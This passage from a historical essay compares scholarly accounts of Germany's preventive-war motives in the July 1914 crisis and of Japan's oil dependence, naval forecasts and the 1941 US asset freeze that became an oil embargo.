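Copeland reduces the dispute to how Germany would have ranked five possible outcomes. They are the status quo (the peace as it stood in June 1914), a negotiated peace (a settlement reached during the crisis), a localised war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war with the support of allies, and a continental war without it. He leaves Britain out for simplicity.

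| Whose ranking | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, according to Copeland | Continental war with allies | Localised war | Negotiated peace | Status quo | Continental war without allies |
| Germany, in the view Copeland ascribes to Trachtenberg | Localised war | Negotiated peace | Status quo | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |
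| France and Russia, in the view Copeland ascribes to Trachtenberg | Negotiated peace | Status quo | Localised war | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |

Copeland borrows two labels from game theory. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve but preferring to swerve rather than crash. In Deadlock, a player prefers a fight to any agreement the other side could offer. Trachtenberg's account fits Chicken, because Germany hoped the other side would back down and ended up in a war it would have preferred to avoid. Copeland argues that Germany was in Deadlock and needed the crisis only to produce a war in which Austria-Hungary fought on its side and Russia got the blame.

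Either ranking can explain the promise to Austria-Hungary on 5 July. A government with Trachtenberg's ranking might value a localised war at 10, the status quo at 6 and a continental war at 0. It should then encourage Austria-Hungary only if it thinks the chance of Russia staying out is above 60 per cent. If it comes to believe that peace now means facing a much stronger Russia in 1917, peace is worth less to it, perhaps 3, and any chance above 30 per cent is enough. It still doesn't want a continental war, but fear of the future has made it accept a gamble it would otherwise have refused. A government with Copeland's ranking would encourage Austria-Hungary whatever the chance of Russia staying out, because it prefers both kinds of war to peace.

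In early July, most German leaders expected Russia to stay out. Trachtenberg points out that even Imanuel Geiss, one of Fischer's closest followers, called this the dominant mood. He adds that Röhl reports the same consensus for 5 July, although Röhl believes Germany decided on war that week. Zimmermann at the Foreign Office was an exception, and apparently put the risk of a wider war at 90 per cent. If Bethmann Hollweg had shared that estimate, his promise would be difficult to explain without something like Copeland's ranking.

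### The change since 1913

Copeland says any account of the war must explain why Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 and urged it on in 1914. He thinks Germany was waiting until it was ready. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Berchtold that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia without an immense loss of prestige. He added that it would be a grave error to force a solution when there was a prospect of settling the conflict later in conditions "essentially more favorable to us". On the same day Moltke told Conrad that a European war must come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs".

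This fits a theory from Copeland's earlier book, *The Origins of Major War*. According to Keck's summary in *The Great Myth* (2014), a declining state starts a major war when it still has clear military superiority but believes that its decline is deep and irreversible. Its leaders will try to wait until their strength is at its peak. On this account, German strength peaked in 1914 because Germany's 1913 army increase was in place and Russia's was not. In the Balkan crises, Germany let Austria-Hungary act forcefully when Russia was unlikely to intervene and held it back when Russia might.

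Moltke's letter fits the theory well, but Bethmann Hollweg's is ambiguous. "More favorable" conditions for settling a conflict could mean a better diplomatic position as easily as a stronger army. Trachtenberg adds that a chancellor who wanted to restrain an ally would naturally stress the danger from Russia, so the letter does not prove that he thought a localised war impossible a year and a half later. The army was ready by June 1914, but at the start of that month Bethmann Hollweg still told the Bavarian ambassador that he rejected a preventive strike. The murder of the archduke and the fear of losing Austria-Hungary as an ally are more likely to have changed his mind over the next five weeks than a military timetable.

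### Riezler's entry of 8 July

Copeland relies heavily on a conversation that Riezler recorded on 8 July to establish what Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg himself preferred. Bethmann Hollweg said that if war came from the east, so that Germany fought for Austria-Hungary and not the other way round, Germany had a prospect of winning it. If war did not come, because the tsar did not want it or a frightened France advised peace, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente. Copeland takes the word "still" to mean that Bethmann Hollweg considered a localised war only second best.

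One adverb is weak evidence for that reading. A man considering two contingencies might use "still" when he came to the second, whichever he preferred, and the sentence about war is only a claim that Germany could win it. Jarausch, who used the same diary, concluded that the chancellor ranked a localised war first.

The diary may not be reliable enough for such a close reading anyway. Riezler may have rewritten the loose sheets that contain the July entries, and Schuker, a historian who agrees with Copeland on most points, calls the extracts published in 1972 "bowdlerized". Their editor, Karl Dietrich Erdmann, had opposed Fischer in the 1960s and had pressed the West German government to withdraw funding for Fischer's American lecture tour. If someone did cut the text to protect Bethmann Hollweg, the full version might support Copeland's argument, but this is speculation.

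Riezler also wrote about the war to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, in letters published only in 2016. On 22 August 1914 he told her that the government had not exactly intended the war but had taken it into account, and that it had broken out at the most favourable moment. He admired how skilfully Bethmann Hollweg had prepared the way for it without revealing his intentions. Schuker cites the letter as further confirmation of German responsibility. It does show that the government had thought about war and found the timing convenient. But "not exactly intended" fits a government that gambled on war better than it fits Copeland's claim that war was its first choice.

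### The declaration of war on Russia

Germany's conduct on 31 July and 1 August gives Copeland his best evidence. The ultimatum to Russia threatened German mobilisation if Russia did not back down within twelve hours, but did not mention a declaration of war, which Bethmann Hollweg was already preparing. The army gained nothing from declaring war on Russia that early, since most of it was going west and did not expect to fight Russia for weeks. According to Copeland, the civilian leaders hid the planned declaration from every senior soldier except Moltke. When the others protested, Bethmann Hollweg said that international law required a declaration before an attack. Yet he held back the declaration against France, which Germany was going to attack first. Copeland concludes that Germany declared war on Russia early to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute agreement.

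He supports this with a story from the memoirs of George Buchanan, the British ambassador in St Petersburg. On 31 July a senior official in the German Foreign Office let slip to a neutral diplomat that the government's only fear was that Russia would "climb down" and accept the ultimatum. The diplomat then told Buchanan. If the official really said this and spoke for his superiors, it is strong evidence against Trachtenberg's reading, because a Russian retreat would have given Germany the localised war it supposedly wanted most. But Buchanan published the remark nine years later, and at third hand.

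Copeland argues that Germany took great care to make Russia look like the aggressor, but it gave up some of that advantage by declaring war first. German preferences on 31 July also don't show what the government had wanted on 5 July. Once Russia had ordered general mobilisation, each day of talks reduced the head start that Germany's plan depended on. A chancellor who had hoped for a localised war all month might by then have feared long negotiations with a mobilised Russia more than war.

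Fischer tried to show that Bethmann Hollweg did not believe this and used the Russian mobilisation as a pretext. He quoted the chancellor as telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that Austria-Hungary had forced it to act. Trachtenberg checked the minutes and found that Bethmann Hollweg was summarising the excuses of the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, before answering them. The chancellor was also talking about the partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, since word of the general mobilisation did not reach Berlin until the next morning. Schuker defends Fischer's use of evidence in general and blames some of the faults on abridged translations, but this quotation cannot support Fischer's claim that the mobilisation was a pretext.

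Moltke's feelings on 1 August are easier to establish. When Lichnowsky's misleading telegram made the Kaiser want to halt the attack in the west, Moltke said that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Müller's diary records the remark but no reaction from the others in the room, so Copeland infers that they either knew Moltke's opinion already or shared it. The remark is good evidence that Moltke did not want peace at that point, which was nothing new. The silence is much weaker evidence of what the others thought, because one of them was the Kaiser, who had just been overjoyed at the thought of avoiding war with France.

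### What Bethmann Hollweg admitted, and what he dreaded

In February 1918, seven months after he lost office, Bethmann Hollweg told the politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the military had claimed that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later. In 1919 he told the historian Friedrich Thimme that this forecast had affected how the government dealt with the Serbian question. Trachtenberg quotes both statements. By then Bethmann Hollweg had an obvious interest in sharing the blame with the generals, but his claim to Thimme is modest, and it matches the letter that Jagow sent to London on 18 July 1914, before the war began.

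Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, two prominent historians of the war, do not accept even that. Strachan holds that Bethmann Hollweg was not thinking in terms of preventive war, and that Moltke's ideas on the subject "played no role in July 1914". Otte writes that the chancellor did not consider preventive war and wanted only to localise the conflict. Trachtenberg thinks the evidence against them is irrefutable.

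Strachan's claim seems too strong. Moltke was away when Germany gave its promise, but Zimmermann had just received the General Staff's studies of Russian power, and two weeks later Jagow repeated Moltke's forecast nearly item by item. Otte's claim is easier to defend if a preventive war means one that a government sets out to start. But it does not rule out the kind of influence shown in the numerical example above, where a government hopes for a localised war but takes larger risks because it fears what peace will bring.

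Much evidence also suggests that the men who risked war dreaded losing it. In April 1913 Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that a world war would probably make all earlier wars look like "a childish game". On 30 July 1914 the Kaiser wrote on a dispatch that "the net has been suddenly thrown over our head". Even Moltke, according to his adjutant's papers, broke down in tears the next night as he predicted that Britain would join in. Fischer and Röhl preferred to quote men who were pleased. A Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the War Ministry when news of the Russian mobilisation came, and Müller wrote that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany appear the attacked party.

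Schuker argues that private diaries deserve more trust than what Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers, since he probably meant those words to reach the Social Democrats. This is fair, but the Kaiser's note and Moltke's tears were private too. Dread of war also does not show which outcome the German leaders preferred. Copeland accepts that they expected a catastrophe and thinks they preferred it to a worse one later, which is plainly how Moltke reasoned. Their relief on 31 July does not show their preference either, because men who already expected war could be relieved that Russia had mobilised first.

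Much of the disagreement goes away if Germany's leaders are allowed to have ranked the possible outcomes differently. Moltke's ranking had been close to the one Copeland gives since 1912. Bethmann Hollweg's was closer to Trachtenberg's, at least until the last days of July, but Moltke's forecast made Bethmann willing to run a risk he had refused in 1913. On that view, the preventive motive was necessary to the decision, but its main effect was to make peace look less valuable. Bethmann's later remark that it was a preventive war "in a certain sense" would then be fairly accurate.

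### Did Russia threaten Germany?

Schuker thinks the fear was close to paranoia. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, railways and fleet. Bethmann Hollweg, Moltke and Jagow assumed without question that Russia would strike once it was able to. Schuker even argues that nobody can reasonably call a war preventive if the threat is ill-defined and lies at some indefinite future time. This is a strong criticism of German judgement, but it is hard to accept as a definition, because leaders can fight to prevent something that was never going to happen.

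Lichnowsky made much the same criticism at the time. In his reply to Jagow's letter on 24 July, he wrote that the General Staff had talked of a war to forestall Russia since Bismarck's day and that the danger had never arrived. He argued that Russia's interests lay in the east, that it had no motive for attacking Germany, and that Germany had no reason to make a second irreconcilable enemy besides France. Jagow had conceded that the current Russian government was peace-loving and halfway friendly, but he worried that governments change and that the mood in Russia was becoming more hostile.

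Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduced the exchange, finds the German worry more reasonable than Schuker does. He writes that "it is not as though the Germans had no reason to worry", though he allows that they might have found better policies. The two are partly answering different questions. Schuker asks whether Russia meant to attack, but for a student of international politics such as Jervis, the capacity to attack is already a problem, because intentions can change faster than armies. Fearon's argument also supports Jervis, since a stronger Russia could have made Germany's position much worse through its demands in the Balkans without invading.

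Moltke and Jagow, however, talked about Germany being crushed, which is far worse than losing influence in the Balkans. A government that expected only harder bargaining would have had much less reason to risk a world war. The German case for fighting therefore depended on the fear of destruction, which had the least evidence behind it.

### The forecast for 1917

The General Staff forecast that Germany would have little chance of winning a war by 1917, but thought it still had a fair chance in 1914. The first forecast rested on real plans, since Russia had adopted the Great Programme and agreed with France on the railways. Copeland stresses that Russia also had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. German leaders did not think they could stop such a country from growing.

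Nobody can check that forecast directly, because the war interrupted the programme it was about. The available evidence suggests that the Germans exaggerated Russian strength. Russian leaders knew in 1914 that their army was inferior to Germany's and that poor transport would slow its concentration. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, had boasted in the press that Russia was ready, but he made sure through informal channels that Sazonov knew how weak the army was. Russia invaded East Prussia in August 1914, and the single German army there destroyed one of the invading armies at Tannenberg that month.

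The tsar abdicated in March 1917, the year by which Russia was supposed to have become unbeatable. Two and a half years of war had done much to bring about the revolution, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened in peacetime. But Schuker is right that Russia might have had a revolution even without a war, or might have expanded in some other direction. Its previous revolution had been in 1905, only nine years before the war. The German General Staff counted the divisions and trains that Russia planned to have and seems to have given little weight to anything that might disrupt those plans.

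The second forecast, about 1914, was also too hopeful. Schuker notes that the right wing of the German attack needed 33 corps to break through, but the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France could carry only 22. Before the war, some General Staff analyses had concluded that surrounding and destroying the French army was, in Förster's words, "absolutely unachievable". The French stopped the attack on the Marne in September. If Germany's chances in 1914 were already poor, it had less to lose by waiting than Moltke believed. Overestimating its present strength can lead a state into preventive war, as can overestimating its rival's future strength.

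### Could Germany have kept up?

Germany's window was also closing partly because the country did not spend more on its military. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg summarises, found that even on the eve of war Germany was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on the military. Another one per cent of national income would have raised that spending by more than a quarter. Ferguson thinks that Germany "could and should have spent more", but that political and institutional obstacles prevented it. He still regards the German leaders' belief that they could not win the arms race as the decisive factor that pushed them into war.

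Stevenson's account of the German deficit and the one-off wealth tax makes the political obstacles look formidable, which is compatible with Ferguson's view. The economy could have supported a larger army, but the governing elites would have had to accept heavier taxes and bargain with a parliament in which the Socialists held a third of the seats. These were small sacrifices compared with a world war. When German leaders said that the balance was moving irreversibly against them, they were treating a domestic political constraint as something they could not change.

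Some Germans doubted that the balance was moving against them. The Hamburg banker Max Warburg and the shipping executive Albert Ballin urged the Kaiser to be patient because they thought Germany was outgrowing its rivals. Germany had the second largest economy in the world, about six times its size in 1850, and its trade was already displacing Austria-Hungary's in the Balkans. Schuker says later statistics support their view. But Warburg and Ballin were looking at industry and commerce over decades, while Moltke was looking at the number of soldiers at the front in the first six weeks of a war. Germany could have been growing stronger economically while its military position worsened. In 1914 the government listened to its military leaders.

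### Why Russia did not wait

If Russia was growing stronger relative to its rivals, it had good reason to avoid a war before 1917. In Fearon's model, a rising state that fears an attack concedes as much as it can now, because it will soon be strong enough to recover its losses. By this logic, Russia would have let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, finished its railways and reopened the dispute later.

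In *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), Levy and the historian William Mulligan argue that Russian leaders knew they were not ready for war but stood firm because they feared they would permanently lose their standing in the Balkans if they abandoned Serbia. In their account, Russia's firmness confirmed German fears about Russia.

A concession over Serbia therefore differs from the concessions in the model, where the rising state gives up one period's share of the stake and keeps its future strength. Russia had already given way over Bosnia in 1909. If it was right about the Balkans, giving way again in 1914 would have led the small states that had relied on it to look for another protector, which would have reduced what it could do in 1917. A rising state has less reason to concede for the sake of time when the concession would also weaken its future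 position.

Russian politics pushed in the same direction. Until his murder in 1911, the prime minister Pyotr Stolypin insisted that Russia was in no position for an aggressive foreign policy. His successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, agreed but had less authority, and the tsar dismissed him early in 1914. Trachtenberg, drawing on the historian Dominic Lieven, writes that the landowners and educated people on whom the regime depended sympathized strongly with the Slavs of the Balkans, and that the press urged the government towards dangerous policies. Sukhomlinov knew that the army was weak and privately warned Sazonov during the crisis, but he took a hard line in official meetings, evidently because he found it difficult to admit the weakness in front of his colleagues.

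Russia also had to protect its alliance with France, because it needed French loans and a French army on Germany's other border. When Poincaré heard that the Russians meant to advise Serbia not to resist an Austrian invasion and to trust its fate to the great powers, he called this an "abdication" and a black day for the alliance. Russia could not ignore such complaints. The tsar hesitated over mobilisation to the end. According to Schuker, he gave way only when Sazonov convinced him that Germany had in effect already chosen war, so waiting until 1917 no longer seemed possible.

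None of this required Russia to want a war in 1914 or plan one for later. But the Germans had decided in advance that a peaceful Russia would back down, so when Russia refused, they took this as evidence that it was planning a war for around 1917.

### Was 1914 everyone's favoured year?

The political scientist Jack Snyder asks in *Better Now Than Later* (2014) why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. This is puzzling because military power is relative, so if Germany was right to prefer 1914 to 1917, Russia and France ought to have preferred 1917. Snyder concludes that the case shows the limits of rationalist explanations, including Fearon's bargaining theory. His explanation is that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's strategic calculations, according to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*,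 a notice from SIWPS, his research institute at Columbia University.

The French evidence shows how worries about allies could do this. France could not be sure that Russia would join it in a war over a colony or Alsace-Lorraine, but Russia would be involved from the start in a war that began in the Balkans. Trachtenberg collects statements, mostly from a 2009 study by the historian Stefan Schmidt, by French officers who were delighted with the circumstances of 1914. General Édouard de Castelnau, the army's second-ranking officer, told the government during the July crisis that it would never find a better occasion strategically. He was not entirely candid, because he privately thought that the army would be technically better prepared in a year. On 6 August, after the war had begun, Poincaré noted that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. France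 would then get a peace without victory and face the same threat again later.

Trachtenberg asks whether Poincaré, too, was thinking to some degree in preventive terms. If he was, a preventive motive alone cannot make Germany chiefly responsible for the war. Copeland answers that France would have been content with peace in June. It most preferred the status quo, under which Russia would keep growing, followed by a negotiated settlement. French leaders compared fighting alongside Russia with fighting alone only after Germany had made war look unavoidable, and anyone would prefer the first. Copeland thinks reasoning is properly preventive when a declining state chooses between war and a peace that is still available, not when it believes war is coming anyway.

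The distinction is useful, but it creates a problem for Copeland because Moltke's argument also began with the claim that war was inevitable. On a strict reading of the definition, Moltke, the most determined advocate of preventive war in Berlin, was not thinking preventively. The two cases probably differ in where the belief came from. In late July the French expected war within days because of what Germany and Austria-Hungary were doing, whereas Moltke had believed since at least 1912 that war would come within years because of what he thought Russia would become.

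Schuker doubts that the French generals' opinions had any effect on policy. The army had little political influence after the Dreyfus affair, and the left and centre-left had won the elections of spring 1914. The prime minister, René Viviani, was prepared to let Austria-Hungary have a limited triumph and made it clear, in coarse language, that he did not care about Serbia. Schmidt found no evidence in the French or British archives that any responsible official proposed using the Balkan quarrel as an excuse for preventive war.

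Levy replied to Snyder in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), and his later work with Mulligan raises the most serious objection to the idea that 1914 suited everyone. Russian leaders knew that 1914 was a bad year for them. They risked war because they thought backing down would be worse, not because they saw an opportunity. Austria-Hungary wanted a quick war with Serbia and did not want to fight Russia. The idea therefore fits only the German leadership and a number of French soldiers.

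Snyder's puzzle still applies to France, but explaining it may require less of a departure from bargaining theory than he suggests. The theory usually compares one rising state with one declining state. With alliances, France could gain on Germany in soldiers and railways and still worry that Russia might not join a later war. France's expected strength in that war depended as much on whether Russia would fight as on the size of Russia's army, so both sides could expect their chances to get worse.

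An article on the political science site Good Authority adds a military reason why so many planners considered whether war would be better this year or next. All the continental powers planned to attack immediately because they believed that attack was the best defence. Each would have done better to stay on the defensive, as trench warfare soon showed. If Moltke had planned to hold both frontiers, a week's difference in Russian mobilisation would have mattered much less.

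## Japan's dependence on American oil and fear of American shipbuilding, to August 1941

German leaders in 1914 thought they could still beat Russia and France. Few Japanese leaders in 1941 expected to defeat the United States outright, since it had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. Their navy could, for the moment, fight the American fleet in the western Pacific, but they expected to lose that advantage. American shipyards would outbuild Japan's over the next three years, and from August 1941 the Japanese fleet was burning oil that Japan could not replace.

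### How much oil Japan had

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The United States produced 63 per cent of the world's petroleum in 1940. The Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) produced only 3 per cent, but they were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

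Historians disagree about how much oil Japan got from the United States. Ahn (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* ("From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo"), compares two estimates for 1938. Miller, in *Bankrupting the Enemy*, puts Japan's total demand at about 46 million barrels, of which the United States supplied about 35 million. The Japanese researcher Satoshi Iwama puts imports at about 38 million barrels, including 27 million from the United States. Ahn gives the American share as 73 per cent for Miller and 71 per cent for Iwama, but Miller's is a share of total demand and Iwama's is a share of imports. As a share of imports, Miller's figure is nearly 90 per cent. A third set of figures, published in Japan in 1953, puts 1938 imports from all countries at only about 32 million barrels, less than Miller's figure for the United States alone.

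The figures for oil consumption and stocks are a little more consistent. The naval affairs site CIMSEC reports that Japanese consumption rose from about 21 million barrels a year in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, or nearly 90,000 barrels a day. Miller's higher figure may include oil that Japan bought to store. The stockpile in 1941 was around 54 million barrels, including 29 million in the navy's reserve. It would have lasted about twenty months at the 1941 rate of consumption. Record estimates eighteen to twenty-four months at normal consumption, and substantially less if Japan mounted major operations in Southeast Asia.

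American estimates of how long Japan could fight also varied. Time magazine estimated that it could fight an all-out war for about fifteen months. In two confidential studies written in March and April 1941, American naval intelligence and the export control office estimated two years.

Japan's planners were more worried about the civilian economy. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated 29 July, listed how soon Japan would need fresh supplies of each fuel in a war. The estimates were about two and a half months for ordinary gasoline, one and a half for heavy oil, between one and five for aviation gasoline, and ten days for light oil. These periods are short because the board excluded the armed forces' existing stocks. The navy could therefore keep sailing well after factories and merchant ships began to run out of fuel, but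 it could not fight a long war without those factories and ships.

### The 70 per cent fleet

The Japanese navy had measured itself against the American navy for decades. In 1907, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, it set a target of at least 70 per cent of American battle strength. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as the Japanese fleet, slightly less than it needed to attack, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough.

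The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of British, American and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5-5-3, and did the same for aircraft carriers (MacDonald 1962). This limited Japan to 60 per cent of the tonnage allowed to either of the other two, which many Japanese officers resented. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

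Japan's withdrawal from the treaty also freed the United States to build more warships. In July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which provided for a 70 per cent increase in naval tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines. The historian H. P. Willmott, whom Record quotes, thinks the act "doomed the Imperial Navy to second-class status".

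*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a monograph written after the war, records the Japanese navy's forecast. In late 1941 the navy put the ratio of American to Japanese strength at about 10 to 7. Counting only ships fit to fight, it put the ratio at 10 to 7.5, because it assumed the Americans had far more useless old vessels. But the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 for Japan. The navy thought Japan could complete at most 300,000 tons a year, even if it devoted all its resources to shipbuilding. It believed the Americans could build five or six times as much as Japan without much difficulty.

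| Year | Japanese strength as a share of American, in Record | Japanese navy's forecast, in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* | American tonnage per Japanese ton, from Record's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | about 70%, or 75% in usable ships | 1.4 |
| 1942 | 65% | not given | 1.5 |
| 1943 | 50% | about 50% at best | 2.0 |
| 1944 | 30% | 30% or less | 3.3 |

Japan was just strong enough by the planners' old rule in 1941 and would fall just short in 1942. The overall ratio understates Japan's strength in the Pacific at the start of the war, because the United States kept much of its fleet in the Atlantic. Record counts ten Japanese aircraft carriers in the Pacific in December 1941 against three American ones, and ten battleships against eight. The Japanese navy overestimated the force it was about to attack, believing that the American Pacific fleet had five carriers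 and eleven battleships.

This forecast had a much firmer basis than Germany's forecast of Russian strength in 1917. Congress had already authorised the ships, and American yards had demonstrated their capacity. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589. The American figure would have been lower in peacetime, but Japan would still have fallen far behind. However, a larger American fleet did not mean that the United States would attack Japan. Roosevelt and his military chiefs regarded Germany as the greater threat and wanted to avoid a war in the Pacific while they dealt with it.

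### From the war in China to the pact with Germany

Japan invaded China in 1937, six years after seizing Manchuria, and by 1941 it had conquered much of the north and centre but could not end the war. Its leaders wanted an empire that would free them from foreign suppliers, but the fighting made Japan more dependent on them because it used up fuel and metal that Japan had to buy largely from the United States. The Cabinet Planning Board conceded in its July 1941 report that Japan had been trying to become self-sufficient since the war in China began and had so far found it impossible.

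In a commentary published with Levy's, Copeland traces Japan's fear of being cut off to the Depression, when other countries restricted trade. Michael Barnhart, who has studied Japan's drive for self-sufficiency from 1938 to 1941, concludes that the bitter rivalry between its army and navy did far more than economics to push the country into war. If he is right, the oil shortage explains when Japan went to war better than why it quarreled with the United States.

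President Franklin Roosevelt's government opposed the war in China but was slow to restrict trade. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, and the treaty expired in January 1940. In December 1939 it asked oil companies to stop giving Japan plans and technical information for making aviation gasoline.

The next restrictions came in July 1940, when Congress gave the president power to control exports needed for national defence. The treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed stopping all oil shipments to Japan and having the British destroy the wells in the Dutch East Indies. Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, objected that this could drive Japan into war with Britain. Roosevelt settled on banning exports of aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher, some lubricants, and certain grades of iron and steel scrap. Japan could still buy 86-octane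 fuel, which didn't reduce the supply for American military aircraft because they used 100-octane.

The gasoline ban did not work well. Ahn reports that Japan bought aviation fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separated the two at home. American exports of ordinary gasoline to Japan over the next six months ran at five times their 1939 average. Japan's recorded imports of aviation gasoline more than tripled in 1940. The Japanese were stocking up because they expected further restrictions, and their purchases gave American officials a reason to demand those restrictions.

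In September 1940 Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina, and the United States banned all exports of scrap iron. On 27 September Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy. It was meant to deter the United States by threatening it with war in two oceans, but it convinced many Americans that Japan was part of Hitler's plans. Washington restricted exports of iron ore and steel in December, and of copper, brass and nickel in January 1941. Japanese steelworks, which had relied on American scrap, now had to use up their stocks and run well below capacity.

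By then oil was the main thing Japan could still buy from the United States, and pressure to stop the sales grew. In April 1941 Charles Yost, a State Department official, drafted a programme to restrict gasoline but leave most other petroleum products alone for the moment. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, urged Roosevelt to cut off the oil at once. Ickes argued that Japan would be too interested in Siberia to respond by attacking Southeast Asia, but Roosevelt refused.

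### The freeze

In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina, as its leaders had decided at an imperial conference on 2 July. From there its forces could reach British Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, so Roosevelt's cabinet knew of the plan in advance. On 18 July the cabinet agreed to freeze Japanese assets in the United States. Roosevelt spoke against halting oil exports completely, because he thought this could lead Japan to attack the Indies and spread war across the Pacific.

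At a cabinet meeting on 24 July, Roosevelt said he preferred to put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then", according to Ickes's diary. That afternoon he met the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records that Roosevelt reminded Nomura that the United States had permitted oil exports to Japan for more than two years.

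In the freeze announced on 25 July, Roosevelt invoked a clause of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to block Japan's dollars. A Japanese buyer now needed one licence to export the oil and another to release the dollars to pay for it. A three-man committee decided on the payments, and its leading member was Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who favoured harsh sanctions. By refusing to release the dollars, the committee could stop a shipment without formally banning it.

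### Who turned the freeze into an embargo?

On 31 July Roosevelt approved a policy that still allowed some oil exports to Japan. *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* recommended limiting gasoline, lubricants and other petroleum products to the amounts Japan had bought in 1935–36, and barring anything that could be made into aviation fuel. Newspapers reported the order in the same terms. Despite its headline, *No Oil for Japan* (1941), in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail, reported that exports of other petroleum products could continue at pre-war levels.

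No oil went to Japan under this quota, because Acheson's committee refused to release the funds to pay for it. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure for rejecting oil applications from buyers without an export licence. The department had not yet decided whether a buyer with a licence could use blocked accounts while Japan had other money available. On 16 August Acheson told Welles that Japan had applied for $2.1 million worth of oil but had export licences for only $180,000 worth. The committee was holding up even the licensed sales.

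In Miller's account, Roosevelt meant the freeze as a temporary measure to bring Japan to its senses, and Acheson manoeuvred to deny Japan the dollars it needed for oil. Two earlier historians, Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley, also held that American leaders had wanted Japan to keep receiving some oil. Anderson blamed the cutoff on a "bureaucratic tangle", while Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own.

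Ahn disputes this. He finds it hard to believe that Roosevelt would let a subordinate overrule him on a question he knew could start a war. A Treasury official's notes of the cabinet meeting on 24 July show that the president did not want to exempt oil from the freeze, and that he expected policy to change from day to day without new orders. At the committee's meeting on 29 July, Acheson said Welles had told him it was best to take no action on Japanese applications until the following week. A State Department economist proposed a complete stop for two weeks to see how Japan reacted, then limited trade in which Japan would pay for oil with silk.

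Welles's letter to Roosevelt of 31 July supports Ahn on one important point. Welles wrote that the committee was holding Japanese applications "without action" and would continue to hold those for oil, and Roosevelt approved the letter. But Welles also wrote that the committee would later grant licences in line with the quota. Roosevelt had therefore agreed to a pause before limited sales, but Acheson's committee never ended it.

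By the end of August Roosevelt almost certainly knew that the oil had stopped. Record writes that he found out after returning from his meeting with Winston Churchill off Newfoundland and chose not to reverse the cut-off. On 28 August Nomura complained to him about it in person. Roosevelt replied only that Japan could have oil within the quota. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, was at the meeting with Nomura and did nothing either. Hull had been saying since early August that only force would stop Japan, and that a complete cut-off of oil was a "deserved penalty" for its move into Indochina.

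Roosevelt left no clear explanation for keeping the embargo in place. Jeffrey Record suggests that he may have thought a reversal would look like a retreat, or that he now considered a Japanese attack inevitable and wanted to weaken Japan first. He also needed the cabinet's hardliners to support his policy in Europe. Miller's description seems right for the first weeks of August, when officials made the freeze harsher than the policy Roosevelt had signed. From late August the embargo was Roosevelt's responsibility, because he knew about it and could have ended it by telling officials to release the money.

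The embargo also depended on other governments, since Japan could have turned to the Dutch East Indies for oil. Acheson met Dutch representatives on 4 August and in effect asked them to join a temporary halt. The Dutch wanted to discuss the political side first, which Ahn interprets as a request for American protection. British and Dutch officials stopped their own exports without knowing how long the American halt would last. The State Department did not formally tell them until 26 and 27 September that its controls had stopped oil shipments to Japan, when it also asked them to keep their own controls in place.

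### Why officials expected pressure to work

Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could believe an attack on the United States would end in anything but disaster. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also trusted the Japanese to have the sense not to attack. They judged Japan's chances in a long war reasonably, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Japanese fleet, said much the same. But Acheson and Stimson gave too little thought to what Japan would lose by not fighting.

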